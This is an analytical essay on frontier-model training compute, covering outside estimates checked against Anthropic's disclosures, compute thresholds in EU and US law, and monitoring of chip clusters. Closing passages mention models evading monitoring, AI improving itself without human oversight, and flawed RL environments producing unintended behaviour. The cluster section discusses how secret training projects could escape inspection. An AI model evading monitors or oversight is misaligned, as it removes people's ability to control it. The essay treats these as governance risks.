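In *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov calculates that one H100 does about 10²¹ FLOP a month at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take 25,000 H100s four months and cost about $150 million at $2 an hour per H100. Anthropic probably spent around $6 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026, so such a run would account for less than 3% of that spending.

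By May 2025, Nesov expected Anthropic's models of mid to late 2025 to use 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. He multiplied the computing power of the cluster Amazon was building for Anthropic, equivalent to 250,000 H100s, by two to four months. *My picture of the present in AI*, on LessWrong, called Mythos and OpenAI's Spud plausibly the first models large enough to make full use of 10²⁷ FLOP. David Sacks, by then no longer the White House's AI adviser, also gave a figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for leading frontier models on 30 November 2026, four days before Anthropic's statement, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

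| Date of estimate | Estimate | Error, judged by Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2025 | Nesov, Anthropic's next models: 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | At least 5 to 10 times too high, if the 2025 models were no larger than most 2026 ones |
| 2025 | Epoch AI, Opus 4: 1.5 × 10²⁶, range 0.5 to 2 × 10²⁶ | Best guess at least 1.5 times too high on the same condition, though the range still holds |
| Before December 2026 | Nesov, Opus 4 series: 3 × 10²⁶ | At least 3 times too high for any 2026 Opus under the limit |
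| 2026 | LessWrong estimate, Mythos: about 10²⁷ | Unknown, because the statement may not apply to Mythos |
| November 2026 | Sacks, leading frontier models: about 10²⁷ | At least 10 times too high for most Claude models, unknown for other companies |

Nesov's largest error came from assuming that Anthropic would use a whole cluster for one training run. Anthropic evidently used far less, which fits Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs account for a minority of R&D spending.

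The threefold error for Opus is partly due to number format, because Nesov counted 8-bit operations and his figure would be 1.5 × 10²⁶ in 16-bit. Anthropic did not specify a format. Nesov has since only halved his guess of the hardware used, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

### Which models the statement may leave out

Nesov thinks the word "most" is compatible with Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less.

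A rough count supports him. If each Mythos and Fable pair counts as one model, Anthropic produced four Mythos-class models in 2026 (Mythos Preview, then versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2) and at least seven smaller ones (Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5.0 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5). Even if all four large models and Opus 5.5 exceeded the limit, six of the eleven would be under it.

McCandlish's other phrase is more informative. He said the models under the limit include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", so there were at least two. Opus 4.6 pushed the frontier in February, before Mythos Preview. The next obvious candidate is Opus 5.5, which scored 177.4 on Anthropic's internal index against 174.6 for Fable 5.1, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post. If no Mythos-class model was under the limit, Opus 5.5 probably was, contrary to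 Nesov's guess. But McCandlish may have meant the best models on general sale, in which case Opus 4.7 would qualify, because few customers could use Mythos Preview.

None of this covers the unreleased models. Anthropic's chart included three, the strongest of which scored 186.3, but Anthropic made no claim about their compute.

### Earlier estimates that outsiders could check

Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in March 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and that future models would be much bigger. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, $20 million to $50 million buys about 1.4 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is within Epoch AI's range of 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably had the same base model. The agreement is a weak test of Epoch's estimate, because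 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the cost of 3.5 Sonnet in nearly the same words that January, and Epoch may have worked from his remark.

The best early success came from benchmark scores. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported results for eight sizes of model, but the company didn't say which sizes it was selling under the names Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. In May 2021 Leo Gao of EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, ran the four models on the same tests and matched their scores to the paper's. He put Ada at 350 million parameters and Babbage at 1.3 billion. Three years later, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reported extracting the widths of those two models, 1,024 and 2,048, and OpenAI confirmed them. The GPT-3 paper gives the same widths for its models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Gao's task was easier than sizing a model today,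 because he only had to choose among eight published sizes.

DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of R1's RL training when it released the model in January 2025. Ege Erdil, then writing for Epoch AI, estimated that it took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or $1 million. DeepSeek published a figure of $294,000 that September, so his dollar estimate was 3.4 times too high. His estimate of operations was further off, since R1-Zero's run accounted for about two-thirds of the chip-hours and used at most about 6 × 10²² FLOP. A cost estimate for RL can therefore be much more accurate than the operation count behind it.

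Later evidence supports outside inferences about which models share a base. OpenAI's nearly identical losses for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 support SemiAnalysis's claim that the three share a base model. Models pretrained separately would probably not match so closely, although o3's slightly lower loss could mean it had some further pretraining. Ord's assumption that Sonnet 3.7 had the same base as Sonnet 3.5 was probably right too, because 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.279 for both. A better base is therefore unlikely to explain the points he credited to RL.

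When xAI published the weights of Grok-2 in August 2025, anyone could find its number of parameters but not the number of tokens it was trained on, so the weights alone were not enough to check estimates of its training compute.

### Price and speed on models of known size

Analysts mostly use price to estimate the size of closed models, where nobody can check the answer, but the method can be tested on open-weight models. In 2025 Together AI, which runs open models for customers, charged $0.18, $0.88 and $3.50 per million tokens for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. An analyst who knew the size of the 70-billion model and assumed that price rises in proportion to size would estimate the largest at 278 billion parameters, when its true size is about 1.5 times that. Starting from the 8-billion model, the estimate would be 156 billion, and the true size is 2.6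 times that. These conditions favour the method, since the prices come from one seller and the models from one family in which every parameter is active.

Price is nearly useless for estimating a model's size when compared across sellers or over time. DeepSeek launched V3 at an introductory price of $0.28 per million output tokens and raised it to $1.10 in February 2025. It charged $2.19 for R1, which has the same architecture, and American companies hosting R1 charged $7 or more. That is a 25-fold range of prices for models of one size. Speed can mislead in the same way. In 2024 Cerebras ran Llama 3.1 70B on its own chips at about 2,100 tokens a second, by its account 16 times as fast as the fastest GPU service. An analyst who didn't know about the chips would have greatly underestimated the model's size.

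A 2.6-fold error in estimated model size can become almost a sevenfold error in estimated training compute. Prices can also be consistent with more than one model size. Anthropic's prices fit both of Nesov's guesses about the size of Opus.

### The forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected OpenAI to have many more chips, and RL to take up so much of training compute that scaling RL further would raise the total. It said that shortages of good pretraining data or RL tasks might keep GPT-6 from using more.

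OpenAI has released GPT-6 models but no compute figure, so nobody can check the forecast directly. The nearest evidence is the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is 0.761, compared with 0.876 for GPT-4.5. Assuming a scaling exponent of 0.15, reaching the lower loss takes 2.6 times as much effective compute if the minimum possible loss is zero, and 36 times as much if it is 0.6. If better methods tripled effective compute each year, they would account for a factor of about 7 over the 21 months between the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining compute could then be anywhere from about a third of GPT-4.5's to five times as much. RL compute is additional, so the forecast is more likely right than wrong.

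However, Anthropic's statement weakens the reasoning behind it. Epoch's middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and in 2026 Anthropic trained record-setting models with half that or less. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. OpenAI may well have chosen larger runs, but it isn't clear that competition forced it to.

### Why a disclosure is an imperfect test

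Anthropic's statement gives only an upper limit, so it can reveal overestimates but not underestimates. For example, it would not have contradicted a guess that Opus 4.6 took 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than GPT-4 took. The errors in the table of Claude estimates are therefore all overestimates. Nesov revised his estimate to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to fit the statement.

It is also unclear what Anthropic counted. Nesov suspects that both companies continue pretraining from earlier copies of their models, so Fable 5.2 may be Fable 5 with more training. He also thinks Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the Mythos 5 base model. In each case, Anthropic could reasonably count only the new training or also include the training of the earlier models, and the totals would differ a great deal. Anthropic also didn't say whether it counted the compute used to generate synthetic text.

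Companies also disclose what suits them. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that rules should apply to large developers starting at 10²⁵ FLOP, and its case is stronger if frontier models fall below 10²⁶. Sacks opposes the lower cutoff, and his figure of 10²⁷ helped him describe that cutoff as a hundred times below the frontier. These interests don't make either figure false, and Anthropic had a reason not to mislead investors because it was in the middle of selling shares to the public.

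The measurements behind a disclosure can favour its publisher too. OpenAI measured loss on its own codebase, as Cotra and Denain point out. For the index scores it published, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models only as the public can use them. Kaplan himself warns that a developer could easily make its loss look worse, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, and still get an equally good model after RL. Developers had no reason to do that while loss was only a research tool, but published figures will be harder to trust if loss becomes the basis for limits on development.

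### The inferences ranked by their record

The ranking below goes by how well each inference has done when someone could check it.

| Inference | What it was checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a model from its API | OpenAI's confirmation | Exact |
| Whether two models share a base | Loss figures from both companies | Right so far, in a handful of cases |
| Total parameters from obscure facts | Open-weight models of known size | 86% within a factor of 3 |
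| Relative size from price | Open-weight models of known size | Off by 1.5 to 2.6 times for one seller's model family, far worse across sellers |
| Total compute of a run | Anthropic's statement | Overestimates of 1.5 to 10 times or more |
| Compute spent on RL | DeepSeek's paper on R1 | 3.4 times too high in cost, about 10 in operations |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | Nothing so far | Estimates run from 2 to 16 times a year |
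| Percentage split among causes | Nothing could check it | No single right answer |

Total compute ranks above RL compute partly because outsiders can put an upper limit on it by counting chips, while no outside evidence limits RL's share of a closed model's training run. Anthropic or OpenAI could settle either quantity for its own models by publishing one number per model. Measuring algorithmic progress would take more, such as a company training an old recipe and a new one at the same large scale and publishing both results. The percentage split of gains among these sources depends on the order in which they are counted, so no disclosure would settle it.

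## What the evidence means for compute-based rules

Lawmakers need a simple way to decide which models deserve attention, and several governments have chosen training compute. Lawmakers can make that decision without knowing what percentage of a gain came from RL.

### What the laws count

Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. According to the Act's preamble, the FLOP count includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

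Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third as much compute as the original training did. If the company can't find out the original figure and the model is above the EU threshold, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ instead.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material changes. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework.

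New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025 brought it close to California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed its own law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The bills now before Congress rely less on FLOP. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, could still lead to limits on compute, because it would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow or restrict "inputs to the development of frontier models", of which computing power is the most obvious.

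### The case for a compute threshold

The argument for a compute threshold has three premises. More compute makes a model more capable, a developer knows before release how much compute it used, and few developers can afford enough to reach the threshold. If all three are true, a regulator can identify the few models that might be dangerous before anyone uses them, without regulating other developers.

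Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, accepts much of this case. Companies decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figure is comparable across companies. When the EU drafted its Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced better models. The article lists three things that have since weakened the link between training compute and capability. Some kinds of training improve a model far more per operation than others, developers use compute in ways that the usual count leaves out, and what a model can do in use also depends on its tools and inference budget.

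### Whether compute tracks capability

RL is the clearest example of unequal returns to compute. Epoch compares GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built from the same base model plus RL that used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest MATH problems. Some of the gain came from longer answers, but a training-compute threshold misses it either way.

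The Commission's one-third rule can also miss large capability gains. A company that had applied R1-Zero's RL to V3-Base would have raised its AIME score by 62 points using at most about 2% of the operations used to train the original model. Epoch's article puts that RL run at a fifth of pretraining, which is also below the threshold. The rule would cover a modification on the scale of Cursor's Composer 1.5, which used more compute for post-training than had gone into its base model.

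As training methods improve, models trained at a fixed compute threshold become more capable. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The table applies this rate to the two thresholds, along with the low and high estimates from the section on algorithmic progress.

| Yearly saving in compute | Compute that now matches a 10²⁵ FLOP model of August 2024 | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP can do what takes 10²⁶ today |
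|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 37 months |
| 6× | 1.5 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 16× | 1.5 × 10²² | 10 months |

A fixed compute threshold won't work for long, and whether lawmakers should lower or raise it depends on what the law is meant to address. If they are worried about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, they should keep lowering the threshold, because training a model with that ability takes less compute every year. If they are worried about whatever the newest models can do, they should raise it as training runs grow, or the law will cover more and more ordinary models.

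Epoch thinks periodic updates to compute-based rules would be enough if only pretraining methods were improving. It doubts they are enough now, because two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in capability depending on how their developers divided it.

None of these laws counts the compute used to run a model. Toby Ord has argued that inference scaling undermines training-compute thresholds, because a developer or user can get better results from a model below the threshold by letting it reason for longer. One critic agreed that it weakens the thresholds but thought the effect too small to change the overall picture. Inference compute does at least matter for testing. The RL-trained system in the toy model scores 30 with short answers and 70 with long ones, so a regulator who tested it on a small budget would badly underrate it.

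Tools widen the gap further. Epoch's example is Claude Code, which gives Claude access to a programmer's files and tools. The extra ability comes from the product's design and requires no additional training compute.

Falling prices make this worse. If the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year, a task that costs $130 per attempt at release should cost about $10 a year later, probably on a different model. A regulator who wants to know what the public will soon be able to do should therefore test with much larger budgets than users have today.

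### What a developer can measure before release

A developer can count the operations it used from its own records much more accurately than anyone can estimate them from outside. It is less clear which operations it should include. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on RL. An older, larger model from the same company, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, generated some of the training text, using another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

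| What goes into the count | Total | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pretraining and RL | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Also generating the synthetic text | 1.15 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Also training the larger model | 4.15 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The second row is close to California's definition and the third to the EU's. The ratio in this example is realistic. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, although Epoch calls that an extreme case. The article also omits reward models, which grade a model's attempts during RL, and the models that Moonshot used to write whole training environments for Kimi K2.

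Distillation causes the largest disagreement, since the last row is more than four times the second. Epoch cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 partly addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Such a clause deals with a company distilling its own models, but it is harder to enforce on a company that collects another developer's outputs through fake accounts, because that company has a strong reason to deny doing so.

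The number format also changes the count, because California's definition doesn't distinguish between 8-bit and 16-bit operations. Older Nvidia chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit operations in the same time, and the newer Rubin chips can do 4.4 times as many, according to Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN on LessWrong. If two companies used the same Rubin chips for the same number of days, the one using 16-bit could record 10²⁶ operations and the one using 8-bit 4.4 × 10²⁶. A developer close to a threshold could stay under it by choosing 16-bit, although it would usually get less training from its chips.

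RL also makes total training compute harder to predict. A company that extends RL because scores are still rising, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3, could cross a threshold late in training without planning to. The EU's two-week notice period allows for this, and adding up the operations isn't hard. The only effect is that the regulator may hear about the model shortly before release rather than before training.

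### How many developers cross the line

If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $150 million, one of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, costs about $15 million. At DeepSeek's rate for V3, it would cost about $19 million. MiniMax, a company well behind the frontier, spent about $141 million on R&D compute in a year. Many companies can therefore afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more will be able to as chips improve.

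DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were well below every threshold described here, so the EU's presumption would not have applied to them. Whether it should have applied depends on what R1 could do, and R1 was not particularly dangerous by the standards of late 2026. But R1 roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning models, so a developer can get close to the frontier with much less compute than the leaders use, particularly if it trains on the outputs of their models.

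Companies can also exceed the compute threshold without being near the frontier. xAI's Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025. If Anthropic's statement about its training compute is right, that is more than four times what most of the much stronger Claude models of 2026 used.

### A filter before the test

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they help regulators choose which models to examine. They don't have to measure capability, because evaluators can then find out what those models do. Epoch describes the purpose of thresholds the same way in its article, and expects that frontier capabilities "will likely continue to arise at the top of compute spend".

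This defence is persuasive when a wrong guess has mild consequences. Under the EU Act, a developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as benchmark results or number of users. Both kinds of error can therefore be corrected. California's law gives officials no similar way to add a model. Its Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and recommends changes, but legislators have to pass them.

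A filter should rarely miss a dangerous model, even if it also catches many harmless ones, which is a reason to set the threshold low. But a low threshold makes smaller developers pay for evaluations. If a thorough evaluation cost $1 million, it would add under 1% to the cost of a $150 million training run and about 7% to that of a $15 million run. A regulator could reduce that burden by starting with a short set of automated tests and requiring the full evaluation only for models that score well on them.

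A filter also has to keep working as training changes. If RL, distillation and inference account for more of the gains each year, more of the dangerous models will fall below any given compute threshold, and at some point evaluating the models above it will no longer find them. Nobody has measured how quickly that is happening, though Anthropic's evidence comes closest.

### If the leading Claude models are below 10²⁶

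Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a Claude model at or below that figure is not a frontier model under the law, even if it advanced the frontier. Anthropic has no duty to publish the law's transparency report when it releases such a model. If no Claude model exceeded the threshold, Anthropic would not be a frontier developer under SB 53.

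California's threshold probably works as intended, separating the strongest models from the rest. If Nesov is right that Mythos and Fable used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold covers Anthropic and its largest models, and misses only the smaller Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models.

Larger models were not always stronger in 2026. Opus 5.5 narrowly beat Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's internal index, so if Opus 5.5 was below the law's compute threshold, the law covers only the weaker of the two models.

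How developers count compute may matter more than the size of any one training run. California tells developers to include the compute used to train the preceding model. If Anthropic makes some models by continuing to train earlier ones, as Nesov suspects, a series of Opus releases could together cross 10²⁶ operations even if no single stretch of training did.

Anthropic publishes system cards for its major releases anyway and has supported a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. The gap in the law matters more for a developer that would rather publish nothing.

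The EU threshold is less affected, since a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP used five times that amount. backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a few small ones may fall below the EU threshold, but it would be surprising if an Opus model did.

### Monitoring large clusters

Several proposals for an international agreement on AI depend on inspectors finding every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN discusses one of these, Plan A, which would make advances in training methods public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. The participants would then have to move ahead quickly enough that smaller, unwatched clusters never became dangerous. backslashN thinks Anthropic's statement suggests that such clusters will be dangerous soon, or already are.

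The table shows how large an undeclared cluster would have to be, assuming 10²¹ FLOP per H100 per month and 1.4 kilowatts of power per chip.

| Training run | Chips needed for a 4-month run | Power | Chips needed for a 12-month run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 75,000 | 105 MW | 25,000 | 35 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 25,000 | 35 MW | 8,300 | 12 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,500 | 3.5 MW | 830 | 1.2 MW |

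Biden's order also told companies to report clusters able to do 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Every cluster in the table is smaller. Inspectors might notice a 105-megawatt site from its cooling equipment, but a 12-megawatt site looks like an ordinary data centre. A government could also spread the chips over several buildings if it accepted slower training.

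Inspectors could instead track chips from the factory onwards, but they would need very complete records, because the 8,300 chips in the table are 0.4% of what Broadcom alone shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Even the manufacturer may not know where a chip ended up. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips reportedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he had been unaware of any diversion, according to Hashim and colleagues.

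Nesov replies that an agreement only needs to catch runs large enough to produce dangerous abilities. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. That keeps the necessary run in the middle row of the table for now, but if the compute needed fell sixfold each year, the run would move to the bottom row in about 15 months.

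Another reader of backslashN's post concluded that training a frontier model takes less compute than people thought, and that better training methods are apparently easier to find. Both make a secret project easier, so a pause based on monitoring could not last as long as Plan A's designers assumed.

A secret project that had to discover its own methods would need many more chips than the table shows, because experiments take most of a developer's R&D compute. That would make it easier for inspectors to find. A project that could read the methods in published papers would need little more compute than the final run takes. By publishing the methods, Plan A removes much of the protection that cluster monitoring would otherwise give, although inspectors also learn from the publications how small a cluster they need to look for.

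A government that trained a model in secret would need many more chips to run millions of copies of it, for instance to automate research. But Ord points out that the copies can run in separate places rather than in one enormous data centre. Monitoring would limit how much a secret model could do, but it wouldn't reliably prevent someone from training one.

### Testing capabilities, or regulating companies

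Capability tests measure what lawmakers care about, and a developer can't avoid them by training more efficiently. All three bills in Congress use them. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER acts would rely on independent organisations. According to Hashim and colleagues, MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

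Test results have wide error bars and depend on how much reasoning and which tools the testers allow. They also arrive only once there is a model to test, whereas a developer knows its planned compute months earlier. Officials can't evaluate every model, so they still need some rule for choosing which to test first.

That rule could be based on the company rather than the model. Epoch notes that regulating organisations avoids disputes over which computation counts. A company-wide rule would also cover experiments, unreleased models and the teacher models used for distillation, which a rule about single models can miss. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, set different duties for developers of different sizes. California already combines the two approaches, with a compute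 threshold for models and a revenue threshold for the heaviest duties.

Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of research. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. R&D spending would be a better measure, and it would also cover a company that replaces one large run with many small ones. Accountants already audit it for companies that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic's filing shows. For private companies, officials would need the power to demand the figures, and a state-backed laboratory abroad could refuse. A spending rule would also miss a small company that cheaply copied the abilities of larger companies' models. Lawmakers could cover most of these cases by applying the rules to any developer that exceeds either a spending limit or a compute limit, and letting officials add other developers based on test results.

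### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which Pachocki wants developers to share as a basis for safety standards. As Kaplan describes the idea, companies would agree on common limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

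A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute because it would not drift as pretraining methods improved. If a developer finds a way to get the same base model with a third of the operations, the compute count falls but the loss stays the same. In the reactions collected by Don't Worry About the Vase, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls loss a natural measure for setting limits, and her colleague Tenobrus thinks it is much better than compute alone. The newsletter's own objections are that loss leaves out post-training and that different tokenizers and datasets make it hard to compare companies.

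According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks a developer could very easily game loss by making the figure look worse. A company gains nothing by inflating its compute figure, because wasting operations moves it closer to a compute threshold. An outside body could test every base model on secret text, but that wouldn't help if the developer had deliberately made the base model look weak.

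His last objection is that companies that can't improve pretraining will put more into RL, which he thinks is more likely to produce behaviour that people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A compute threshold that counts RL creates a weaker version of the same incentive, because a company near the limit would choose whichever kind of training adds the most capability per operation. Lorica notes another Anthropic concern, that companies held back by a limit could spend the wait finding better ways to train.

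Anthropic has a stake in this question because its own gains may depend heavily on RL. OpenAI has one too, because its lead in published loss figures would give it influence over the scale. The objection about GPT-4.5 and o3 holds regardless, because it is based on OpenAI's own losses. A limit on loss would also need one shared test, since each company now measures loss on its own code.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The third is probably the most relevant to his main worry, AI that improves itself without human oversight, but it is also the hardest to measure. METR used Anthropic's internal records and still found that reasonable analyses gave very different rates of acceleration, even before considering how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

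He also links these measures to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait for a period after training a new frontier model before using it to develop stronger ones. This rule would cover what a company does with a model, regardless of the model's training compute or loss. To enforce it, officials would have to see how the company uses its models internally, which current compute thresholds don't require anyone to disclose.
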